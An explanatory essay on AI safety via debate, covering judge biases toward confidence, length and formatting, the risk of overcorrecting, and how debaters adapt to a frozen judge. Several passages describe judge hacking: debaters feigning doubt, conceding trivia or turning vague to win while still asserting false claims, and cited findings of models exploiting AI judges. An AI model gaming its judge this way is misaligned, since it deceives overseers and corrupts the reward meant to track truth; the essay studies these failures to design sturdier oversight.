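# Overcorrection and Debater Adaptation When Debate Judges Are Trained to Distrust Rhetoric

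## How debate is judged and why judges are taught to discount rhetoric

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which answer is correct. During training, that decision determines the debaters' rewards. The method works only if the judge responds to what the debaters claim, but judges also respond to how they say it. Confident wording, length, tidy formatting and citations can all influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured an average shift of 8.6 percentage points among 369 human judges.

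Developers therefore try to make judges discount these presentation cues, but this can fail in two ways. The judge may start to penalize correct answers for being confident or fully explained. Debaters trained against the new judge may also learn to adopt whatever style it now favors, such as brevity or expressions of doubt.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original game. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate, since users want the model's opening answer.

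"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to learn everything about either place, because each debater looks for the one objection that would rule out the other's proposal, and this search brings out the points that decide the choice.

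Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question for any given setting. If the claim holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They conceded that training an AI to be maximally convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and they had no easy fix. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would let them settle on a shared lie, because the trainer has no independent definition of honesty to check them against.

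The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" could not test the effects of rhetoric, because the debaters used no language and could not lie about the evidence they showed. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen in the debate, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

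### One question under three protocols

Take the question whether fingernails keep growing after death. (They do not. The skin around them dries and draws back, so more nail shows.)

In an assigned-sides debate, one debater has to defend "no" and the other "yes", whatever either model would have answered on its own, and the judge picks one. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, but for experiments they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. Later experimenters have often done the same, because it guarantees that one side is right and the other wrong, which lets them score the judge's decision.

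In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer answers "no" and explains about the skin. The critic attacks this answer, perhaps for citing no measurements, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Nobody has to argue for "yes". Versions differ in how much freedom the critic has. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at Google DeepMind and rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the proposer's answer.

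In consultancy, a single model argues for either "yes" or "no", and no opponent replies. Experimenters use it as the baseline that debate should outperform, and usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. It also stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers without hearing from an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

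In consultancy, judges agree with the consultant too readily. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it believed right and wrong answers equally often, its accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, no better than chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

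An opponent helps with this, at least for people. In experiments with 507 human participants, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading an assigned-sides debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after reading a debate, the judges were wrong more than four times in ten. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. Consultancy is also a weak baseline to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

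### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In debate, the score comes from the judge. Kenton and colleagues run their AI judge eight times on each exchange and reward the proposer with the fraction of votes in its favour, r, and the critic with 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The assigned-sides scheme in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, uses the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of one answer, its defender receives a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. In both schemes, correctness affects the reward only through its influence on the judge.

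The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the amount. Random errors favour a given habit on one question and penalise it on the next, so they mostly average out over thousands of attempts, though they slow learning. Steady errors keep favouring the same habit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a judge accepts wrong answers 30% of the time when they are worded plainly and 40% of the time when they are worded emphatically. Whenever the model fails to find the right answer, emphasis adds 0.1 to its average reward, and training will reinforce it whether or not the model intends to mislead.

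Being right may raise a model's reward far more than emphasis does. But the model may not yet have the skill to answer a hard question correctly, whereas it can use emphasis on every question. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn to exploit judges easily because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

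Judge hacking occurs when a debater raises the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being correct more often. In training, the typical sign is a reward that keeps climbing while accuracy stalls or falls. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. This hypothesis fits their results, since in every set-up they tried, a single model training against an AI judge learned to exploit it.

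Debate is supposed to guard against manipulation by giving each debater an opponent. Asked whether rewarding wins also rewards manipulation, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point the manipulation out, and on the judge to side only with debaters who argue in good faith. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a judge who can act on the warning and an opponent who would do better by exposing the manipulation than by copying it.

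### Making a judge discount style

AI judges have consistent errors of this sort. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored judges for susceptibility to twelve biases, including length and assertiveness, and overall scores ranged from 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (lower is better). Those models are old now, but it would take evidence to show that newer ones are free of the problem. The direction of the errors also varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that three preferred longer answers, one was about neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones.

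The easiest remedy is for the developer to add a line to the judge's prompt telling it to focus on substance and ignore citation style, length and polish. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes this as common practice. An instruction written for judges that favor long answers could make a judge that already prefers short ones less accurate.

Developers can also train the judge on examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes test pairs of this type. One pair is about what happens to hair and fingernails after death. The wrong answer is that their growth is an indisputable fact, and the right answer is a mild statement that nothing in particular happens. Such pairs work as training material only when mixed with other kinds, because if the confident answer is wrong in every pair, a judge can score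 perfectly by always choosing the less confident one.

Statistical adjustment changes the judge's scores without changing the judge itself. The developer estimates from many verdicts how much length alone adds to a score, then subtracts that amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds a test before this step, using about forty labelled items to check whether the judge's preference for length is spurious for the task.

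That test matters because a presentation cue can carry information. Overcorrection means giving a cue less weight than its real link with correctness warrants, or counting it against an answer. In the simplest case one can write the warranted weight down, as a change in log-odds:

warranted weight = ln [ P(cue | correct) / P(cue | wrong) ]

Suppose that, among arguments that look equally good in substance, 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones are worded confidently. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a judge who gave an argument a 50% chance of being correct before noticing its confident wording should move to 60%. A judge who moves to 90% still has the original bias of trusting confidence too much. One who stays at 50% has overcorrected a little, and one who drops to 40% has overcorrected badly.

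In a hypothetical debate over whether fingernails grow after death, the debater defending "no" explains firmly and at some length that nails grow only where living cells divide, that this stops soon after death, and that retreating skin makes the nails appear to grow. The debater defending "yes" offers two modest sentences about what undertakers seem to have noticed. A judge who has learned that firm answers tend to be false picks "yes".

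Adaptation is the change in debaters' arguments caused by training them against a particular judge. It isn't bad in itself, and Irving and colleagues were counting on it to make debaters honest. But in another invented case, the defender of "yes" is trained further with the judge just described. It learns to open by admitting uncertainty, concede a trivial point about toenails, and stop after three lines, while still making the false claim. It wins more often but is right no more often than before, so this adaptation is judge hacking.

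Adaptation also changes how much weight a judge should give a cue. Hedging may have been more common in correct arguments when the developer measured it, but once every debater hedges, the ratio in the formula goes to 1 and the cue carries no information. A frozen judge, which receives no updates while the debaters train, keeps giving hedging its original weight. That weight is now wrong, even if it was exactly right when training began.

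### General suspicion and suspicion of a style

The harm a distrustful judge does depends on the debate protocol and on whether the judge distrusts all arguments or only some ways of arguing.

If a judge must pick a winner, becoming equally suspicious of both arguments doesn't change the result. For example, a judge in an assigned-sides debate who would once have scored the two arguments 7 and 5 out of 10 might now take 3 points off each, making the scores 4 and 2, and the same debater would win. If the judge may decline to choose, more debates end undecided and the rewards shrink, but neither side benefits. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* uses this kind of judging, in which a judge who has not seen a fully satisfactory case should stay at 50-50.

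A proposer-critic judge is comparing one answer with a standard for acceptance. If the standard is 6, the proposer's 7 passes and the same argument marked down to 4 fails, whether or not the critic has found a flaw. Distrusting the critic equally does not restore the balance, because a judge who believes neither party has no grounds for accepting the answer, and the critic collects when the judge rejects it. Under the eight-vote rule, a correct answer that falls from six votes to three raises the critic's pay from 0.25 to 0.625 for an identical critique. (This assumes that rejection is the judge's default. A judge under instructions to accept unless the critic proves an error would lean the other way.)

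Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, because false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This argument, which would favor a generally suspicious judge, considers only the effect on the proposer. When the critic is also being trained and receives 1 − r, every false rejection rewards a bad objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about this, since they keep only the proposer's first answer, discard the critic's part, and regard some advantage to the critic as a sign that the protocol is working as intended. Even so, a judge can become suspicious enough to reject right and wrong answers alike, in which case the proposer's attempts all score about the same and it learns little from training.

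There is also evidence that a judge can reject more wrong answers without becoming more suspicious in general. On three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. The judges who benefited checked the critic's claims against the problem. On the other two pairings, where judges mostly treated the critic's disagreement itself as evidence, debate made no difference.

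Suspicion of a particular style does not cancel out in either protocol. In the earlier example with scores of 7 and 5, if the judge subtracts 3 points for confidence alone and only the better argument is confident, that argument drops to 4 and loses. In a proposer-critic debate, the damage depends on which debater uses the style. A penalty for length falls mainly on the proposer, who has to set out a whole solution, while the critic needs to identify only one error. A penalty for blunt language may instead fall on the critic, so that a wrong answer survives a blunt but correct objection.

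Asking the judge to choose between two candidates does not solve this. Kenton and colleagues tried it without a critic, showing the judge two attempts at the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit that judge faster than one who saw a single solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

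## Which features of an argument a judge should discount

Two tests help a developer decide how much weight a judge should give a presentation cue: whether the cue currently correlates with correctness, and how easily a debater with a wrong answer can copy it. The correlation determines the right weight for the arguments debaters produce today. The ease of copying gives some idea of how long that weight will stay right once debaters train against the judge. Confidence, for example, seems to correlate weakly with correctness, but almost any debater can sound confident.

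### What confidence is worth before debaters adapt

Suppose, for illustration, that debaters argue confidently for correct answers 80% of the time and for wrong answers 50% of the time, and hedge the rest of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for confidence and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for hedging.

The judge in an assigned-sides debate compares two answers, so wording helps only when it differs between them. If the two debaters' styles are independent, that happens in half of all debates:

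- correct answer confident, wrong answer hedged: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- correct answer hedged, wrong answer confident: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

When exactly one answer is worded confidently, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is correct. A proposer-critic judge has only one answer to assess and learns less from its wording. Starting from even odds, this judge should put the probability that the answer is correct at 62% if it is worded confidently and 29% if it is hedged.

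Suppose the content of the debate favours the confident answer 3 to 1, and the confidence itself favours it 4 to 1. Odds from independent evidence multiply, so the combined odds are 12 to 1. A judge who ignores style has odds of 3 to 1 and still decides correctly, but a judge who counts confidence 4 to 1 against an answer gets odds of 3 to 4 and decides incorrectly.

A judge who ignores style picks the less likely answer only in some close cases, when the content favours the hedged answer by less than 4 to 1. If the content favours the hedged answer 2 to 1, for example, the full evidence still favours the confident answer 2 to 1, so this judge will be wrong two times in three. A judge who penalises confidence makes the same mistakes and also picks the less likely answer whenever the content favours the confident answer by less than 4 to 1.

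All of this assumes that confidence provides evidence beyond the content of the argument. If debaters sound confident because their arguments are stronger, a judge who has already credited the arguments would count the same evidence twice by also crediting their confidence. Confidence and argument strength are hard to separate. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated causal questions, and a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. It was unclear whether the confident critiques were better or the models were reacting to the confidence score itself. To find the ratio for confidence alone, a developer has to compare arguments of similar substance.

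Real answers show a weaker link than the invented ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and coded the wording of the replies. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. If a correct answer competed with a wrong one and only one of them contained a hedge, the odds that the unhedged answer was correct would be (0.889 × 0.247) / (0.111 × 0.753), or about 2.6 to 1. Part of this link could arise because hard questions attract both hedges and mistakes, which wouldn't help a judge comparing two answers to the same question. But the odds ratio was still 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions, so most of the link seems to remain.

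Rewarding hedging in these models would therefore be a mistake, but penalising it would not help a judge much. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. This means a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen correct one 56% of the time, counting ties as half. When Sadi and colleagues forced the models to guess by removing a necessary detail, for example by asking for a chief's tribe without naming the chief, the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be chance. The study mostly compares hedged with plain wording. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely", so it provides little evidence about emphatic wording.

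The link between confident wording and correctness also varies with the model and the questions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, counting a refusal to answer as zero confidence. On one set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for gpt-oss-120b. On another set, it was 0.57 for GPT-5 mini and 0.68 for gpt-oss-120b. A ratio measured on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

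### When debaters respond

Now suppose we freeze the judge who counts confidence 4 to 1 against an answer, and train debaters against it. Debaters with wrong answers adapt first and hedge 90% of the time, while those with correct answers stay confident 80% of the time. The chance of a confident correct answer facing a hedged wrong one is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. When one debater is confident and the other hedges, the odds are now 36 to 1 that the confident one is correct. A judge who just rewards hedging is right in 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%, of these pairs, which have grown from half of all debates to about three quarters.

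Then the debaters with correct answers start hedging more too. Once they also hedge 90% of the time, the two kinds of mixed pair are equally common (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 each), so hedging no longer helps the judge identify the correct answer. The frozen judge still credits hedging, but only 18% of debates are still mixed, so the damage is smaller than it was midway through training. A developer who tested the judge only before and after training would miss that larger damage.

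Retraining the judge midway doesn't obviously help. At 36 to 1, the judge would learn to trust confidence more than before, and debaters with wrong answers would then have an incentive to sound confident again.

### Why free signals lose their value

Economists have a standard account of when a signal stays informative even though people pursue it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see applicants' schooling but not their productivity. The employer sets wages based on beliefs about how schooling relates to productivity, applicants choose their schooling based on those wages, and the employer revises the beliefs after seeing how productive the new hires are. The cycle settles when new hires are as productive as the employer expected. Schooling can stay informative only if it is easier for productive applicants to get than for others.

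In Spence's numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount y of schooling costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the schooling, because it costs them less than the raise of 1 and costs the others more. If schooling cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

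Saying "certainly" or "perhaps" does not directly reduce a debater's reward, so neither word meets Spence's condition unless something later in the debate makes the debater lose reward for using it. Setting out a derivation comes closer, because a derivation of a wrong answer must contain a false step, which the opponent may find.

Spence's applicants know how productive they are, and how hard it is to send a signal depends on the applicant. Often neither is true of debaters. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which a single model trains to beat a copy of itself. That model is equally fluent in hedging on either side, so if hedging is harder on one side, the difference has to come from the answer it is defending. If the model also doesn't know which answer is right, it can't decide to hedge only the wrong ones, and the 36 to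 1 stage could not come about through deliberate choice. It might still come about if training teaches the model to hedge whenever it has little evidence, because a wrong answer often leaves a debater with less evidence to present.

The theory of cheap talk deals with messages that don't directly affect either party's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will report only roughly where the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the report becomes more informative as the two parties' interests become more alike. A debater wants to win whatever the truth is, so their interests are about as far from the judge's as possible. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, gives the limiting result that if the sender always wants the same one of two decisions,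 no equilibrium message is informative. There are exceptions when the receiver has more options. For example, a seller who only wants to make a sale can usefully tell a buyer which of two goods is better, since this raises the chance that the buyer takes one of them. This exception doesn't apply to a debater, who wants the judge to accept one particular answer.

This result doesn't justify discounting every argument in a debate, because its cheap-talk model assumes that the sender can send the same messages whatever the truth is. But a debater can't produce a quotation that matches the text if the text doesn't contain it, and a false claim may draw a refutation that a true one wouldn't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable evidence as two extremes of a continuum. Bare confidence belongs near the cheap-talk end and checked quotations near the verifiable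 end.

Other assumptions of cheap-talk models also fit debate badly. The receiver in these models responds as well as it can to what each message means, but a frozen judge keeps following its old rule after the meaning has changed. The sender is assumed to know the truth, which a debater may not. In that case, the debater's confidence can at most reflect the evidence it has found. Adding a second sender can make cheap talk more informative. In one construction that Wolitzky presents, the receiver gets the truth by threatening a decision that both senders dislike if their reports disagree. No such decision exists in a zero-sum debate, because any decision that hurts one debater helps the other.

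Strategic classification, a more recent computer science theory, starts from a fixed rule and is closer to what happens when debaters train against a frozen judge. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and Contestant then alters its features at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains from any change that wins acceptance at a cost below 2. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success well until parents fill their attics with unread books. Jury can allow for some of this by requiring more books than it otherwise would. If changing the feature costs nothing, no threshold helps, since everyone can reach it.

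Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Debaters in training receive a reward after every decision and may see thousands of them, so they don't need to read the judge's instructions to learn the rule.

The same work tested its method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network and noted that some features are hard for a spammer to give up. For example, removing the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. The corresponding feature in a debate is the false claim. A debater defending a wrong answer can change the wording around that claim, but must still get the judge to accept it or something that implies it.

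Jury wants to classify Contestant by its original features, so the model treats every change as gaming. This is too harsh for debate, where training may lead debaters to find better evidence or, if the protocol lets them choose, to switch to the correct answer. The judge should credit both. The model also assumes that Contestant knows the rule fully and responds to it perfectly, whereas training finds weaknesses gradually and misses some. Finally, the model has no opponent, and in a debate any difficulty in changing features comes mainly from the opponent.

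### The two tests applied to seven cues

The entries below give the rough results of the tests for the cues a developer is most likely to meet. Several are judgements based on the structure of debate, because only a few of the cues have been measured.

| Cue | Does it go with correctness now? | What does copying it cost a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Weakly, and not for every model | Nothing, unless an opponent exposes the claim |
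| Hedging | Weakly, with wrong answers | Nothing, unless an opponent shows the doubt is feigned |
| Length | Depends on the task and the user | Little if unanswered points count, more if one flaw is enough to lose |
| Step-by-step explanation | Probably, if someone checks the steps | Little for the layout, more for the steps |
| Unchecked citations | Unclear | Almost nothing |
| Quotations checked against the source | Probably, if they are relevant | The debater can't invent them, but can select misleadingly |
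| Answers to an opponent's questions | Probably, if the questions are good | Potentially the most |

Tao and colleagues unintentionally showed how easy it is to imitate any degree of confidence. To build a collection of hedges, they asked four models to write ten expressions at each of five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain, for each of 200 questions, or 40,000 expressions in all.

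Numerical confidence may carry more information than confidence expressed in words, though the evidence conflicts. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. A cue that is the same for every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. In newer tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's numerical scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, better than its ordinary wording on every set of questions. However, the model was not being rewarded for winning with those numbers, and a debater can change a number as easily as it can change its wording.

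Length varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave answers about 45% longer when the user stated any identity, such as being a patient or a physician, than when the user stated none. Whether padding helps a debater depends on the judge's rule. Irving and colleagues contrasted their design with competitive debating, where leaving an argument unanswered counts against a debater. That rule rewards padding, because each extra point takes up the opponent's time. In their own design, a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so each extra claim is another chance to lose. Length could then become a costly signal of the kind Spence described, provided that the opponent can find the flaws. It would not be such a signal in a long argument whose faulty step neither debater can locate.

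Judges should treat the layout of a step-by-step explanation separately from its steps. Any debater can easily add numbered points and the word "therefore", but a step such as "nails grow only where living cells divide" commits the debater to something the opponent can test. An instruction to distrust polished explanations is likely to make judges discount both, even though testable steps are one of the few things that a debater defending a wrong answer finds hard to supply. Judges also have a reason not to demand ever more steps. In Spence's example, once the required schooling is high enough to deter less productive workers, raising it further only burdens the more productive ones.

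People misjudge these cues as well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sorts human judges' mistakes into categories, including "Overweights honest debater style" for decisions based on superficial behaviour. A dishonest debater would want to learn the manner that judges associate with honesty.

A citation that nobody looks up is close to a bare assertion, since a debater can attach a plausible reference to any claim. A quotation is better evidence when a program can compare it with the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and they put quotations from it in special tags. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. The judge's instructions in *On scalable oversight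 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* use the same system and add that words in ordinary quotation marks count as unverified and deserve no trust.

The mark of verification should raise the judge's trust only that the quoted words occur in the story, because that is all the program checks. The judge still has to decide whether they support the answer. A debater can quote a character who is lying, or stop before the sentence that reverses the meaning. The opponent then has to supply the missing context, and the judge has to notice it. Debaters were also instructed to point out when an opponent had offered no quotations, which helps if the text directly supports the true answer and hurts if the judge has to infer it.

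Answers to an opponent's questions may be hardest to fake, because the opponent chooses the subject. In the version of debate in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, each model can question a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate, in front of the judge. The earlier copy hasn't seen how the argument developed afterwards, so it can't tailor its answer to what the debater needs later. Suppose a debater has said that nails "continue to advance" after death. If the opponent asks the earlier copy whether this means that new nail forms or that skin retreats, the debater can't switch meanings later without the judge seeing it. The style of the answers is as easy to imitate as any other style. Their consistency is harder to fake, but only if the opponent asks about the right thing.

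### Vague claims that nobody can refute

Penalising confidence may push debaters towards claims too vague to refute. Take a proposer-critic judge who accepts an answer 70% of the time if it rests on a specific claim that the critic fails to refute, 40% of the time if it rests on a vague claim, and never after a successful refutation. Let the critic refute 10% of specific claims made for correct answers and 60% of those made for wrong ones. (These figures are invented too.)

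A correct answer then does better with a specific claim (0.9 × 70% = 63%) than with a vague one (40%). A wrong answer does better with a vague claim, since a specific one succeeds only 0.4 × 70% = 28% of the time. Debaters therefore have an incentive to be specific only when their answer is correct, so specificity is evidence of correctness. If the developer then trains the judge to distrust firm statements, and its acceptance of unrefuted specific claims falls from 70% to 40%, correct answers win 36% of the time with specific claims and 40% with vague ones. Every debater then becomes vague, and the judge can no longer use specificity to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

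A judge could disregard both hedging and emphasis, and credit each claim for how much it rules out. "New nail cells stop forming soon after death, I think" would then earn more credit than "there is absolutely no doubt that nails behave strangely after death", which is confident but almost empty. But qualifiers often affect what is claimed as well as how confidently. "Usually" may express doubt or accurately describe how often something happens, and a judge trained to react to the word can't tell which. Even the human raters in Sadi and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on how uncertain the wording was until they reread the definitions and scored it again.

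Vague objections from the critic are also a problem. If a critic writes that a proof "may have gaps", the proposer has nothing specific to answer. A judge who credits such an objection for its modesty will reject correct answers without evidence, so an objection should have to name the step it attacks.

### Making feigned doubt costly

Writing "I may be wrong" takes little effort, but the rules of a debate can make it risky. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. How often the opponent would have to succeed can be calculated. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) does the calculation for institutions such as lenders that can check what applicants report.

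In their model, faking stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection times the loss on being caught equals or exceeds the gain from faking. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant misreports. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Whether a cue can be gamed therefore depends partly on how often somebody checks it.

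Suppose the judge accepts a debater's wrong answer 30% of the time when it is worded plainly and 50% of the time when the debater feigns doubt. If exposure leads to certain rejection, feigned doubt succeeds (1 − p) × 50% of the time, where p is the chance of exposure, so it no longer beats plain wording once p reaches 40%. An opponent who can't see what the debater believes would find it hard to expose feigned doubt that often. A penalty larger than rejection would lower the threshold, but a reward that runs from 0 to 1 doesn't allow one.

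An opponent could ask what the debater is unsure of and which finding would resolve the doubt. Someone with real doubts can usually name such a finding. The developer could also ask the model the same question many times outside the debate and measure how often its answers agree. In tests by Tao and colleagues, this kind of agreement separated GPT-5 mini's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81. If a model gives the same answer every time but expresses grave doubts about it to the judge, the doubts are probably feigned.

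The comparison makes most sense when the debater has chosen its own answer. In an assigned-sides debate, a model that believes nails don't grow after death may have to argue that they do. If it says it isn't sure, it is being honest, but a judge who rewards that doubt favors the debater with the worse answer.

Checking also produces false accusations, and these fall on debaters with genuine doubts. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that when honest people are taken into account, the best amount of checking is the least that deters faking. They also found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. The planner's choice looks right for training debaters, because a severe penalty based on a poor detector would teach them never to admit doubt, and the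 developer would again get confident wrong answers.

### The case for discounting informative style

A judge may do better to underweight a cue even while it goes with correctness, because any credit the judge gives it also pays debaters to fake it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make this case mathematically. A designer wants to estimate some quality of a person but sees only a score. The person inflates the score in proportion to the weight β that the designer puts on it, and some people are better at inflating than others. In their simplest worked case, with the scales normalised and the constant part of the estimate chosen as well as possible, the designer's expected squared error comes to

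error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

where the first term is the information lost by using the score too little and the second is the damage from the gaming that the weight provokes.

Before anyone games the score, the right weight is 1. Keeping that weight after people respond gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the score. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data settles at about 0.68, which matches the evidence at that point and gives an error of 0.32. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. People game the score less at that weight, which makes it more informative, so a weight of 0.74 would seem justified by the data, but the designer does best to stay at 0.59 and leave some of that information unused.

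This designer overcorrects on purpose. The gain over regular re-estimation is modest in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be large in others. The designer must also commit to the lower weight, since anyone looking at the new data will be tempted to raise it. Freezing the judge secures that commitment, because repeatedly retraining it on recent debates would move the weight back towards 0.68.

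The best weight for a feature approaches 1 as inflating the score becomes hard and 0 as it becomes easy. The model assumes that people respond in proportion to the weight, which may be too optimistic for debate, where training can reinforce an effortless habit as long as it earns any reward. A weight near zero is therefore reasonable for bare confidence and bare hedging, particularly when the developer has only a rough estimate of the current ratio. In the example with 4 to 1 odds, this means losing the close calls that wording would have settled correctly. The same reasoning supports keeping most of the weight on verified quotations and answers under questioning, which are harder to fake.

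In this model, the best weight on an informative score is always above zero. The model can therefore justify a judge who gives confidence little weight, but not one who counts it against an answer when confident answers are more often correct.

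## Instructing an AI judge to ignore presentation

The easiest way to make a judge give a cue less weight is to ask it to in the prompt. But an instruction shifts the weight from its starting value without setting it to a chosen one, so the developer first has to find out whether the judge gives the cue too much weight or too little.

### How judges lean without the instruction

*Judging the Judges* measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers, each consisting of an answer and a copy with filler added. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge unaffected by padding scores 0. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are hard to distinguish from zero. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated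 copy of a complete one, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So GPT-4o and Claude favored longer answers when the extra length added content, but not when it was filler.

Formatting had a larger effect. Given the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, four of the judges favoured markdown, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two human annotators who saw 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

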